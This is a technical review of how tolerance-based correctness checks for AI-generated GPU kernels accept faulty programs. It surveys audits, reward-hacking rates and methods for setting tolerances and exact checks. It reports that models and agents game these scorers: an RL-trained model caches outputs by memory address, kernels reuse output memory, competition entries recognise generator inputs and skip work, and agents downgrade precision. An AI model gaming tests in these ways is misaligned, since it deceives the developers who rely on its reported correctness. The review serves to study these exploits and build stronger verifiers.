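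For kernels, *CUDA-L1* (2025) comes closest to answering this question. Its model, trained with reinforcement learning to speed up CUDA code, learned to save an output and return it whenever a later input had the same memory address, even if the input's values had changed. The saved output should then have been wrong, but in "a few cases" it passed because it differed from the right answer by less than the tolerance.

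A saved output can easily earn reward when a task's result barely depends on which random numbers it receives. The mean of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so a single saved mean would keep passing at a tolerance of 0.01. But "a few cases" is not enough to tell how often this happens.

Measuring this rate properly looks feasible. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 steps, with 16 responses per task and up to three turns per response. That gives roughly 14,000 kernels even if each step covered only one task. Retesting a fifth of them would take about as much work as an existing audit of 2,638 kernels.

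### The 2,638-kernel audit

Shah and Shrestha ran that audit on the public data that Liu and colleagues used for supervised training in *Dr. Kernel*. The data consists of kernels that GPT-5 wrote when prompted. The audit didn't cover kernels that the trained models wrote after reinforcement learning.

The data contain 8,920 kernels, of which Shah and Shrestha took 3,134 from seven families of operations, such as matrix products, softmax and sums. They kept the 2,970 with a recorded speedup. The data don't record correctness separately, but the scorer timed only kernels that had passed its check, so a recorded speedup indicates that a kernel passed. They then dropped 51 kernels that had no floating-point input to vary and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test environment, leaving 2,638.

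Their verifier tests twelve properties, which they call contracts, following Veit's *Kernel Contracts*. Two of the tests, on gradients and on hardware limits, applied to none of these kernels, so the table gives the other ten. Each percentage covers only the kernels to which the test applied.

| Property tested | Kernels that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Returns NaN and infinity where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
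| Right values on varied inputs, including zeros, 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 608 | 23.6% |
| Works at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keeps an fp32 running total when given fp16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Small error when a sum is reordered | 351 | 13.7% |
| Right values in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treats subnormal numbers as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Right on an input built to expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
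| Identical output on five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

In total, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one test. Some of these failures are debatable. For example, a KernelBench-style task specifies one shape, so a kernel that works only at that shape arguably satisfies the task.

Shah and Shrestha therefore put more weight on a narrower count of 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, whose failures don't depend on a tolerance. Of these, 868 turned a NaN or an infinity into an ordinary number. Without the NaN and infinity test, the count falls to 229 kernels, or 8.7%. Of those, 126 gave output that varied between runs, 62 failed to run, 25 returned the same memory on every call and 16 caused a GPU error.

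### Did these faults earn any reward?

Hiding NaNs probably earns very little reward, because the usual random inputs contain none. Most of the other 229 kernels aren't clear cases of numerical exploits either. Failing to run is not a numerical exploit, and output that varies between runs often just means that GPU threads added the same numbers in a different order. Shah and Shrestha call such a kernel wrong under any tolerance, but the variation may be far smaller than the rounding error any sensible tolerance allows.

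A kernel can raise its reward without a numerical error by returning the same memory on every call. Shah and Shrestha found a matrix-product kernel that did this and attribute its recorded speedup of 4.04 to this reuse. If a program called the kernel twice, the second result would overwrite the first.

The test of values on varied inputs is more relevant, because failing it means a kernel returned a wrong number rather than just mishandling a NaN. But many of those 608 kernels may have failed only on extreme inputs that the original scorer never used. Such a kernel gained from its fault only if handling those inputs correctly would have made it slower.

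The running-total test has a similar limitation, because a kernel's treatment of fp16 inputs couldn't have affected its reward if the original scorer supplied fp32 inputs, as KernelBench normally does. Kernels with short sums could also use an fp16 total and still pass the test, because in the calibration runs such a total crossed the error limit only in sums of 2,048 terms or more.

The narrower count is 59.1% for reductions, such as sums and maximums, and between 25% and 35% for each of the other six families of operations. The figure for reductions may be higher because many of them take a maximum or minimum, which can easily drop a NaN. Without the reductions, the overall figure would be 31.6%.

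### Comparison with KernelBench's check

Shah and Shrestha ran the same kernels through KernelBench's original check, with both tolerances at 0.01.

| | Passed the audit | Failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by KernelBench's check | 985 | 1,487 |
| Rejected by KernelBench's check | 14 | 152 |

Tightening a tolerance can only turn acceptances into rejections, so a check that was merely stricter than KernelBench's would disagree with it in one direction. The observed disagreements, split 1,487 to 14, are close to that pattern. The argument that this imbalance must reveal a blind spot wrongly assumes that a merely stricter check would disagree in both directions.

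Other results support Shah and Shrestha's conclusion better. Of the 1,487 kernels, 958 failed a test that doesn't depend on a tolerance. When they switched to KernelBench's newer tolerances, including 0.0001 for fp32, 1,263 kernels still passed KernelBench's check and failed the audit. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the audit's choice of properties and inputs to test.

KernelBench's original check also rejected 166 kernels (6.3%) that had a recorded speedup. These rejections suggest that a recorded speedup isn't a fully reliable sign of correctness, though differences in hardware, software or random inputs could explain some of them.

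### How well the audit holds up

The obvious objection is that the verifier rejects too much, and Shah and Shrestha offer four defences.

They ran seven of their own kernels through it, and all seven passed. This is a fairly weak control, because they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances, and the test of other shapes applied to only one. It did reveal a missing input check in their code, which they fixed. Well-tested kernels written by other people would have made a stronger control.

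They also added errors of known size to correct outputs to see where each test began to fail. In the main test of values, a correct kernel had a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, the limit was 4 × 10⁻⁵, and a wrong kernel's error was about 2 × 10⁻³. Both errors differ from the limit by a factor of more than 50, so ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain failures on similar operations. The margin is much smaller in the test with a deliberately awkward order of addition, where a wrong kernel's error is only 1.2 times the limit.

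The third defence is that Shah and Shrestha's copy of KernelBench's check, which they wrote for their comparison, agreed with the original on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels, differing on 15. This makes the count of kernels KernelBench accepts credible, but it does not show whether the verifier was right to reject 1,487 of those kernels.

Shah and Shrestha traced by hand 31 kernels that KernelBench accepted and the verifier rejected. They judged 16 to be plainly broken, 8 to have real errors that matter only under a strict enough tolerance, and 7 to be out of scope. They picked cases from every type of failure, so we can't scale these proportions up to all 1,487. They also drew the sample before applying all their filters, which later removed one of the 31. Still, nearly a quarter of the cases were out of scope, which suggests that the 62.1% figure includes some kernels that most programmers would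 accept.

The result also depends somewhat on software. On an older version of PyTorch, 68.6% of a usable sample of 245 kernels failed at least one test.

### Two audits of Sakana's archive

Sakana AI published an archive of about 30,000 CUDA kernels for KernelBench tasks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated them, so they too come from a prompted model.

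Shah and Shrestha tested 213 of the level-1 kernels that Sakana's system had marked correct. All 213 failed at least one test, mostly because they were written only for fp32. Excluding the precision tests, 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed. Of these, 37 failed at another shape, nine treated subnormal numbers differently, four gave varying output and one returned wrong values. Some kernels failed more than one test.

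Wrong values therefore appeared in about 0.5% of these kernels, compared with 23.6% in the *Dr. Kernel* data. None of the failures behind the 20.2% was a hidden NaN, which is surprising because CUDA's maximum function drops NaNs. The two sets differ in model, programming language and mix of operations, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. But a fifty-fold gap on the same test is a good reason not to quote either figure as typical of generated kernels.

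Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reported a higher figure for kernels from the same Sakana project. They sampled three kernels for each level-1 task and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the project's kernels. The share counted as correct fell by 31 percentage points.

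Most of the reported causes are not numerical. KernelBench varied the numbers in its inputs but not their shape or memory layout, so a kernel could pass even if it mishandled other shapes or layouts. Another reported cause is that some tasks have outputs that barely respond to random inputs, such as the mean of a softmax, which is the same for every input.

Their worked example is a LayerNorm kernel that uses the one-pass variance formula, but the fault they claim is that it reads uninitialized memory when it has more threads than data. In the code they print, though, every thread first writes its partial sum, which is zero for a spare thread, so it isn't clear that the kernel fails for this reason.

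The 31 points are a share of all the kernels, including those that had already failed, so the failure rate among accepted kernels must be higher. If KernelBench had accepted 80% of all the kernels, for example, that rate would be 31/80, or about 39%.

Sakana's researchers report in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that their system's average speedup on KernelBench levels 1 and 2 fell from 3.13 to 1.49 once they excluded tasks with known flaws. One of those flaws was outputs small enough to hide errors, but others, such as slow reference programs, had nothing to do with precision.

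### New inputs under the same checker

All these audits used tests that were stricter than the original scorer's or otherwise different, so a sceptic can always blame the new tests. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only the inputs.

They studied a competition run by GPU MODE, a community of GPU programmers. The task was QR factorisation, which splits a matrix A into two factors, Q and R, that multiply to give A. The columns of Q are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The checker required every returned number to be finite and set two limits:

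‖R − QᵀA‖ ≤ 20nε‖A‖ and ‖QᵀQ − I‖ ≤ 100nε,

where n is the number of rows, ε is 2⁻²³, I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix by its largest column sum. For n = 1,024, the first limit allows an error of about 0.24% of the size of A. Entries that passed competed on speed, and the winner ran 107 times as fast as the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's own routine.

Fountoulakis and colleagues generated 1,050 test cases with the competition's own generator and used the competition's checker to test the five fastest entries on them. The winner failed 155 cases, and the others failed 46, 327, 3 and 357. The baseline passed every case. The winner returned infinities or NaNs on some inputs with redundant columns.

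Four of the five entries contained code that recognised particular kinds of matrix from the generator. One of them checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a nearly redundant type, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns. The skipped columns presumably add so little that the result stays within the tolerance. If so, the tolerance allowed the entry to run faster.

This is the clearest evidence that optimising for speed can favour numerically unreliable programs. It covers only five entries, which Fountoulakis and colleagues chose because they were the fastest, so the failure rate among all entries could be much lower. Some entrants used coding agents, but no model was being trained. The fifth-ranked entrant described nearly 2,000 agent-run experiments in fifteen days.

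### Smaller counts

*KernelBench-Verified* includes an audit of 453 kernels that passed its hidden tests and beat the faster PyTorch baseline. Two language models read the code, and both flagged six kernels, four of which the paper classes as hacks.

One judge alone, a Claude model, flagged another eight kernels (1.8% of the total). They used incorrect algebra for transposed convolution, but their outputs happened to fall within the tolerance, so this is close to a direct count of wrong programs that a tolerance let through. The other judge, a GPT model, flagged 34 more (7.5%), mostly over NaNs and other edge cases. The judges agreed on only six of the 48 kernels that either one flagged, so all these counts are rough.

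*Omokage* describes 66 solutions in which agents used narrower number formats to beat the calculated speed limit for the original format. The paper selected these 66 from solutions that had already passed a hidden accuracy check, so they can't show how often such attempts fail.

A shorter format doesn't always make the answer less accurate. In 41 of the 66 cases, the agent called library code that imitates fp32 multiplication by using several bf16 numbers for each fp32 one. A count of precision downgrades based only on the formats in the code would wrongly include these 41.

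A further search of the passing solutions in *Omokage* found 14 that gave wrong outputs on other permitted inputs. The paper's one example, a program that stopped too early on a 2,000 × 1,501 grid, has a bug unrelated to rounding.

The highest published rate comes from *SpecBench* (2026), which studies reward hacking by coding agents. In 73.8% of its evaluations on kernel tasks, the agent's visible score rose without a real improvement. The figure doesn't separate numerical causes from others.

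### The rates side by side

The table leaves out experiments in which researchers planted the faults or cheating examples themselves.

| Source | Population | What the figure counts | Rate | Numerical cause? | Model under training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Shrestha | 2,638 accepted Triton kernels | Failed any test | 62.1% | Partly | No |
| Shah and Shrestha | Same | Failed without a tolerance | 39.5% | Mostly NaN and infinity | No |
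| Shah and Shrestha | Same | Same, leaving out NaN and infinity | 8.7% | Partly | No |
| Shah and Shrestha | 213 accepted CUDA kernels | Failed a test other than precision | 20.2% | Mostly not | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | Sakana's kernels | Drop in share correct | 31 points | Mostly not | No |
| Fountoulakis and colleagues | Five fastest QR entries | Failed on new inputs | 5 of 5 | Yes | No |
| *KernelBench-Verified* | 250 problems, seven models | Any model failed a hidden test, leaving out problems the faster baseline also changed | 11.6% | Partly | No |
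| *KernelBench-Verified* | 453 fast kernels that passed hidden tests | Wrong algebra within tolerance | 1.8% | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Agents' submissions | Precision downgrade, caught | 6.4% | Yes | No |
| Saba and colleagues | CudaForge kernels with a speedup | Lowered precision | 24% | Yes | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 879 evaluations | Wrong softmax within tolerance | 2 kernels (0.2%) | Yes | No |
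| Huang and colleagues | Kernels that passed unit tests | Harmed a language model's accuracy | 52% | Partly | No |
| *SpecBench* | Agents' kernel evaluations | Score rose without real improvement | 73.8% | Not separated | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Level-2 kernels | No generated kernel ran | 20%, falling to 3% | No | Yes |
| Zhang | Short Python programs | Inflation of training reward | 8.4 points | No | Yes |
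| Wang and colleagues | Three circle-packing runs | Best score gained noticeably from the tolerance | 1 of 3, inferred | Yes | Yes |

For prompted models and agents, the rates in rows with a clearly numerical cause range from 0.2% to 24%, excluding the five QR entries. This range includes some submissions that earned no credit, because Lin and colleagues' scorer caught the downgrades it counted. Many of the CudaForge kernels, however, had passed KernelBench's tests. Some readers would also accept a kernel that lowers precision but stays within the tolerance. Excluding precision downgrades leaves wrong programs that passed because of the tolerance, at rates of about 0.2% to 1.8%.

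The evidence supports only the claim that numerical exploits occur in models under training. *CUDA-L1* reports a few cases, and the circle-packing scores imply one more. The rate could be negligible or large, and it probably depends heavily on the tolerance, the tasks and how much the reward favours speed.

The rates in the table can't be meaningfully averaged, because some are shares of kernels and others are shares of problems, submissions or whole training runs. In *KernelBench-Verified*, for example, at least one of the seven models failed a hidden test on 14% of the problems. The share of model-problem pairs with a failure could be anywhere from 2%, if only one model failed on each of those problems, to 14%, if all seven did. Some rows also describe the same kernels or draw on the same archive, so an average would count some data more than once.

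## Choosing a tolerance from error analysis

A scorer accepts wrong candidates if its tolerance is too loose and rejects correct ones if it is too tight. *Measuring the Checker* measured how often KernelBench's check accepts wrong candidates when it uses the official inputs and sets both tolerances to 0.01. The check accepted 16.9% of 7,384 planted faults, although each fault could be exposed by some valid input. It accepted 78.6% of the 271 faults that lowered precision.

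A better tolerance fixes only part of this problem. On a slightly larger set of faults, the stricter protocol from *KernelBench-Verified* raised detection by 8.5 percentage points, with 4.5 points from the tighter tolerance and 4.0 from the rescaled inputs.

A good tolerance lies between the largest error a correct program makes and the smallest error a wrong one makes. In Shah and Shrestha's test of reordered sums, the second was about 8,000 times the first, so their tolerance of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ left a wide margin on both sides.

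Sometimes no tolerance can reliably separate rounding error from an incorrect computation. In the 131,072-product task, dropping the last product changes the sum by less than 1, and ordinary fp32 rounding can change it by about 0.7, so only a different input can reliably distinguish them.

### The reference

The scorer measures the candidate's error against the reference, so the reference's error should be negligible. For an fp32 task, computing the reference in fp64 achieves this, because fp64's unit roundoff is about 540 million times smaller. Adding a million positive numbers in fp64 gives a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹⁰.

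The scorer should first round the inputs to the task's format and give the same rounded inputs to both programs. Otherwise the measured error includes input rounding that the candidate didn't cause, as in the earlier example of x − 1, where rounding the input to fp16 shifted the answer by 2.3%.

For the fp16 and bf16 tests in their audit, Shah and Shrestha rounded the inputs and weights once to the 16-bit format and then computed the reference in fp32. An fp32 reference computed this way is usually accurate enough for a 16-bit task.

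The reference output can stay in fp64. Rounding it to the format under test, as *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* does, can double the apparent error. Suppose the true answer is 1.50049, just above the midpoint between two fp16 numbers. The reference rounds up to 1.50098. A candidate that computes 1.50048 before its final rounding returns 1.5. The two outputs differ by 0.00098, although the candidate is within 0.0005 of the true answer.

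A reference computed in the candidate's own format can be much less accurate than the candidate. *Beyond atol and rtol* gives an example from the gradient of RMSNorm in bf16. The kernel returned 0.00146484, the fp64 answer was 0.00146491, and PyTorch's bf16 reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too large. With PyTorch's default test tolerances and same-format references, the check rejected all 480 runs of two correct kernels from vLLM.

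An fp64 reference also exposes tasks that the scorer shouldn't use. *Measuring the Checker* found two complete architectures in KernelBench whose official fp32 reference fails the benchmark's tolerance against its own fp64 result. One produces outputs as large as 10²⁰ and fails at 352 positions. The other is off by up to 0.74 and fails at 9,379 positions. The paper concludes that no fp32 program can be judged on these tasks, which is a little too strong because a more stable fp32 program might match the fp64 answer. But a scorer that uses the official fp32 output as its reference would probably reject that program.

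### Deriving the threshold

Shah and Shrestha derive their limit for a sum of N terms from the way rounding errors accumulate:

limit = 4 · ε · √N · scale,

where ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number in the format (twice the unit roundoff) and scale is the size of the data. The limit grows with √N because independent rounding errors partly cancel.

For N = 4,096, √N is 64. In fp32, ε is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so the limit is 4 × 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ × 64, or about 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ times the scale. This agrees with the limit of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ above. In fp16, ε is 0.000977, so the limit is 0.25 times the scale.

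A limit of 25% is unreliable because a kernel could skip almost a quarter of the terms and still pass if the terms are equal. The limit could also reject a kernel that follows fp16 arithmetic exactly, because a running total of 4,096 ones stops at 2,048, which is 50% too small.

Requiring an fp32 running total solves the problem. The sum then needs an allowance of about 0.00003, and rounding the result to fp16 adds at most 0.00049. Together, these give a tolerance of about 0.0005, nearly 500 times tighter than 0.25. Shah and Shrestha's separate running-total test checks this requirement with a limit of 0.02.

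The multiplier has to be fairly large because the scorer compares many outputs and rejects the candidate if any one of them fails. *Beyond atol and rtol* calculates it as

λ = √(2 ln(8M/δ)),

where M is the number of outputs and δ is the acceptable chance of a false reject in the whole check. With 65,536 outputs and a chance of one in a million, λ is about 7.3. This λ multiplies the unit roundoff, which is half of ε, so Shah and Shrestha's multiplier of 4 corresponds to a λ of 8. The two methods nearly agree at this size.

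The scale should come from the magnitudes of the terms being summed, not the result. Suppose 4,096 standard normal numbers add up to 0.001. Their magnitudes add up to about 3,270, which gives an fp32 limit of 0.1. Using the result as the scale gives a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸. If the running total reaches 50 along the way, a single rounding there can add an error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 60 times that limit.

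The √N rule also assumes that rounding errors don't repeat, and *Beyond atol and rtol* gives a simple case where they do. A program rounds the number 1 + 3/512 to bf16, which changes it by 1/512, then multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds the products. The same error occurs 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. Treating the errors as independent gives a limit of 1.42, so the correct program fails every time. Errors from the matrix units on the two GPUs in the study also accumulate instead of cancelling, because the units tend to round towards zero.

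Real kernels also combine sums with divisions, exponentials and other operations. The paper describes a tool, numoracle, that tracks rounding errors through all these steps. The user writes the operation in code similar to PyTorch and states the number format of each step. The tool then computes the answer in fp64 and a separate error limit for each output. It recalculates the limits for each input, so it allows more error in a row that magnifies rounding errors without loosening the check on other rows.

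In tests of 13 operations from three kernel libraries, numoracle rejected none of the 33,960 runs of correct kernels on either of two GPUs. It detected 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four sets of fixed tolerances. Three of the eight faults it missed put a small constant in the wrong place in a normalisation formula, which barely affects ordinary rows. It did detect all three on rows where the constant matters.

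In a separate test with extreme inputs, numoracle gave no verdict on 3.7% of calls to correct kernels because it couldn't rule out fp16 overflow. A training scorer would need a rule for these cases, such as drawing another input.

The extra computation takes little time. Calculating the limits and checking the outputs took about 21 milliseconds on the faster GPU, while *Measuring the Checker* reports about 200 seconds to compile one kernel by PyTorch's usual route. The larger burden is the human effort of writing reference code, which took 10 to 29 lines for each of the Liger-Kernel operations. A mistake in that code can cause false rejects. During development, one reference described a bf16 product as fp32, and numoracle rejected correct kernels until an audit found the error.

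### Fitting the threshold to correct runs

Fitting a tolerance to measured errors avoids the error analysis but requires a kernel known to be correct. Sarkar's calibration study, described earlier, set each tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the largest error in correct runs. This raised detection of buggy runs from 73.2% to 82.4%, with 1.1% of correct runs falsely rejected. Youden's index, the detection rate minus the false-reject rate, rose from 0.73 to 0.81.

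The largest gains were for softmax bugs that depend on the input shape. Detection of the kernel that fills spare positions with 0 instead of minus infinity rose from 28% to 66% of runs in fp16 but stayed at 61% in fp32. The false rejects were mostly in operations whose errors are usually very small, such as LayerNorm and sigmoid, where an occasional larger error exceeds a limit based on typical runs.

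At a false-reject rate of 1.1% per run, a scorer that requires each kernel to pass on five inputs will reject about 5% of correct kernels, if false rejects are independent across inputs. Sarkar's figure is also probably too low, because Sarkar counted false rejects on the same runs used to set the thresholds, all from one GPU model.

*Beyond atol and rtol* tried the same rule on new runs. It fitted the thresholds on ordinary random inputs of one shape, then tested them on several shapes and distributions. They rejected 32% of correct runs for Liger-Kernel, 31% for Unsloth and 41% for vLLM. This is a harsher test than Sarkar's, because Sarkar fitted the thresholds on many shapes and more than one distribution, but it shows that fitted thresholds can fail badly when the inputs change.

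Fitting a tolerance works much better when the inputs stay the same. For each operation and format in Liger-Kernel, the paper found the smallest tolerance that accepted every correct run on its main inputs, without using any information about the faults. These tolerances detected 47 of 53 faults, and numoracle detected 50. But the same tolerances rejected about half the correct runs on rows chosen to magnify rounding errors. A training scorer controls its own inputs, so fitting is reasonable if the developer refits the tolerance whenever the input generator changes.

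No single fixed tolerance per operation seems to handle both kinds of input well. The paper evaluated 400 ways of tuning tolerances for Liger-Kernel. Those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs detected no more than 31 of the 53 faults.

Setting a tolerance is even harder for fused kernels, because one threshold has to cover the errors of several operations. *MKEvolve* reports that every fixed threshold it tried on fused bf16 operations either rejected correct outputs or missed bugs. It instead checks the result of each operation separately, with a limit equal to the largest error in 20 correct runs plus three standard deviations. This works only if the candidate kernel exposes its intermediate results, but a fully fused kernel is usually fast because it doesn't write them to memory.

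### Probing the reference

Lin and colleagues choose a tolerance by probing the reference repeatedly, with a 25% margin. This method requires no formula or second correct kernel and is easy to automate across hundreds of tasks, but it covers only the kinds of error the reference makes.

The scorer could instead run the reference in both fp32 and fp64 on every input and allow the candidate a fixed multiple of the largest difference between the two outputs. CANN Bench's ratio of errors, described earlier, follows similar reasoning. The limit would widen on inputs that magnify rounding errors and tighten on easy ones. The main weakness of this method is that an unstable reference would produce a loose limit, so a developer should first remove tasks such as the two architectures above.

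For plain sums and matrix products, the derived threshold is probably the best choice because it needs no data and doesn't depend on a particular kernel. Fitting and probing are more useful for operations that nobody has analysed.

### Measuring the error

A threshold also depends on how the scorer measures error. The elementwise closeness test checks each output separately. The relative Frobenius error combines all the outputs into one number by dividing the square root of the summed squared errors by the square root of the summed squared correct values. Another measure divides the largest error by the largest correct value. Error can also be measured in units in the last place, which is the number of steps from one representable number to the next between the correct output and the candidate's.

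The table compares four wrong outputs with the correct fp16 output (100, 1, 0.001, 0).

| Candidate's output | Largest relative error | Relative Frobenius error | Largest error / largest value | Largest error in units in the last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 1, 0.001, 0) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 16 |
| (100, 2, 0.001, 0) | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1,024 |
| (100, 1, 0, 0) | 100% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 5,145 |
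| (100, 1, 0.001, 0.0001) | infinite | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1,678 |

With both tolerances at 0.01, the elementwise test rejects only the second candidate, which doubles the 1. It accepts the third because the missing value is smaller than the absolute tolerance.

Agarwal and colleagues require a relative Frobenius error below 2% and a largest error below 5% of the largest value. These limits reject the all-zeros softmax kernel, whose error is 100% on both measures. They accept all four candidates in the table because the output of 100 dominates both measures and hides mistakes in the smaller outputs.

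The two measures complement each other in large arrays. If the correct output is 10,000 ones and the candidate returns 0 for one of them, it passes on Frobenius error, which is only 1%, but fails on largest error, which is 100%. A candidate that makes every output 3% too large passes on largest error but fails on Frobenius error.

Units in the last place adjust to the number format and the size of each output, so they suit single operations that should be correct to the last digit. They work badly near zero. The fourth candidate's error of 0.0001 may be ordinary rounding left over from subtracting numbers near 100, but it counts as 1,678 units because fp16 has that many values between 0 and 0.0001. Unlike the derived limit, none of the four measures accounts for the terms that produced each output.

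Some scorers also let a few outputs fail. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written kernels used in language-model systems, accepts a kernel if a set share of its outputs meets the tolerance, so that one unlucky rounding error doesn't fail a good kernel. But if the required share were 99%, a kernel could leave 327 of 32,768 columns unwritten and still pass. A separate limit on the largest error would catch this if those columns should contain large values.

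### The cost of false rejects

*KernelBench-Verified* scored the same generated kernels at two fp32 tolerances. The table shows results for four of its seven models on single-operation tasks. Speedups are geometric means over the tasks each model solved.

| Model | Correct at 0.001 | Speedup | Correct at 0.0001 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.85 | 83% | 0.85 |
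| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46 | 71% | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 0.32 | 72% | 0.64 |

The stricter tolerance removed mostly slow kernels from the average, so GPT-5.5's kernels went from slower than PyTorch on average to faster, even though no individual kernel sped up. GPT-5.5 also lost its 16-point lead in correctness over Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The paper attributes this to rounding in large reductions such as LayerNorm, BatchNorm and softmax. That explanation is doubtful for some of the tasks. KernelBench's softmax task can't be among those lost, since even an output of all zeros passes it at a tolerance of 0.0001. If the remaining speedups didn't change, the 16 tasks that GPT-5.5 lost had an average speedup of about 0.16, and the 24 that Kimi K2.6 lost averaged about 0.04. Kernels that slow are more likely to be simple convolutions or matrix products. PyTorch may have computed the reference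 outputs for those tasks in TF32. If so, the strict tolerance would have rejected accurate fp32 kernels because of error in the reference.

False rejects could encourage reward hacking during training. If the scorer rejects correct custom kernels for harmless rounding differences but doesn't block calls to PyTorch's own operation, responses that make those calls may be the only ones that pass, because their output usually matches the reference exactly.

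Harsher inputs can cause false rejects too. *Measuring the Checker* rebuilt a published testing method that scales inputs across six powers of ten, and the rebuilt method rejected correct kernels 107 times. In a sum of 4,096 products, multiplying mixed-sign inputs by 300 pushed a correct fp32 kernel outside the 0.01 tolerance. Much larger inputs of a single sign caused no false rejects, because the output grew with them and the allowed error grew with the output. The paper's remedy is to run a known-correct kernel on every new input and discard any input on which it fails.

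Mistakes in the scorer's code can be far more damaging than a slightly strict tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues computed relative error by dividing by the correct value, or by 10⁻¹² if the correct value was smaller than that. Where the correct output is 0, an error of 0.1 then becomes a relative error of 10¹¹. Three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of that size. In another case, the scorer didn't reset the random seed before creating each of the reference and the candidate, so they got different random weights and correct convolutions appeared to have errors of 140%.

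These were two of ten measurement mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found in their own experiments. They found four of the ten by running a hand-written, known-good kernel through the whole scorer. The same test takes little effort before a training run, and a developer can repeat it whenever the tolerance, the inputs or the scorer's code changes.

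## Checks without a tolerance, exact arithmetic and proof

A scorer can use exact-equality checks, which need no tolerance, to look for faults that don't depend on how close two numbers are, such as returning 0 where the reference returns NaN or leaving part of the output unwritten.

### Four exact checks

The test for non-finite values described earlier compares the positions and signs of the NaNs and infinities in the two outputs. Suppose the reference returns (0.5, NaN, ∞, 2). A candidate that returns (0.5, 0, ∞, 2) fails because it has 0 where the reference has NaN. One that returns (7, NaN, ∞, −3) passes because the test ignores finite values, so the test has to run alongside a closeness test.

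Running a kernel several times on the same input and comparing the outputs bit for bit can expose reads of uninitialised memory and race conditions, in which one thread reads a number before another has finished writing it. The comparison misses errors that are identical on every run, as well as some races. *Measuring the Checker* reports that KernelBench's check missed 27.8% of planted synchronisation faults, and attributes this to small, regular workloads that rarely trigger the race. Running such a workload five times may not trigger it either.

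To find outputs that share memory, the scorer calls the kernel on one input, then on a different input, and confirms that the first output hasn't changed. It must keep a reference to the first output throughout, because PyTorch may otherwise reuse that memory legitimately. A kernel that copies a saved answer into fresh memory passes this check, but it should fail the closeness test because the input has changed.

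A scorer can easily find unwritten output by supplying the output memory and filling it with NaNs before the kernel runs. The softmax kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output would have left NaNs almost everywhere. If the correct output can contain NaNs, the scorer can run the kernel twice with different fillers and look for positions that differ between the runs. A kernel that writes zeros everywhere passes both checks. The scorer built by Lin and colleagues rejects all-zero outputs when the reference's output isn't trivial, but a kernel could evade that rule by writing a tiny number.

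### When bitwise agreement is unfair

GPU threads often combine partial sums with atomic additions. Each thread adds its part to a shared total in one uninterruptible step, so no addition gets lost, but the order varies between runs and the rounding varies with it. A correct kernel can therefore return slightly different outputs each time, and rejecting it for that is unfair unless the task asks for reproducible results. Atomic additions of integers don't have this problem because their order doesn't change the total.

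Requiring the candidate to match the reference bit for bit is an unfair test for any kernel that reorders a sum, even if the kernel produces the same output on every run. The requirement is reasonable for operations that only move or select numbers, such as a transpose or a maximum.

Whole-number inputs make exact comparison fair for many sums too. In KernelBench's matrix product with 131,072 terms, if every input is a whole number between −3 and 3, no product exceeds 9 in size and no partial sum exceeds 1,179,648. fp32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so every order of addition gives the same bits. The scorer can then require exact equality with the reference, which exposes a loop that stops one product early. No sensible tolerance could detect that fault on the usual inputs. Any variation between repeated runs on these whole-number inputs also points to a real fault,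 even in a kernel that uses atomic additions.

This test can't detect a kernel that rounds its inputs to fp16, because that rounding leaves small whole numbers unchanged. It would also wrongly reject some fast convolution methods that multiply by fractions such as 1/6, which binary formats can't store exactly.

### The twelve gates

Shah and Shrestha's verifier has twelve tests, called gates, three of which compare outputs exactly. These three cover non-finite values, repeated runs and subnormal numbers, and the gate for repeated runs also checks whether outputs share memory. Rejecting a kernel over subnormals is debatable, because many production kernels deliberately replace them with zero for speed. No gate tests directly for unwritten output, though leftover data would often show up as wrong values or as differences between runs.

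Most of the other gates use tolerances. Two gates had nothing to test in the audit. One compares a kernel's gradients with finite differences, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the input. The other checks that the compiled kernel fits the hardware's limits on registers and on-chip memory. A similar check on AMD hardware would have caught Wafer's kernel, which requested too much on-chip memory.

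Shah and Shrestha test their verifier with nineteen deliberately broken kernels. Each uses one trick, such as returning its input, saving an answer, adding in fp16, replacing infinity with a finite number or working at only one shape. The verifier must reject all nineteen and accept the correct reference, so a verifier that rejects everything fails the test. Veit similarly requires every contract to have one implementation that satisfies it and one that violates it but still passes basic tests.

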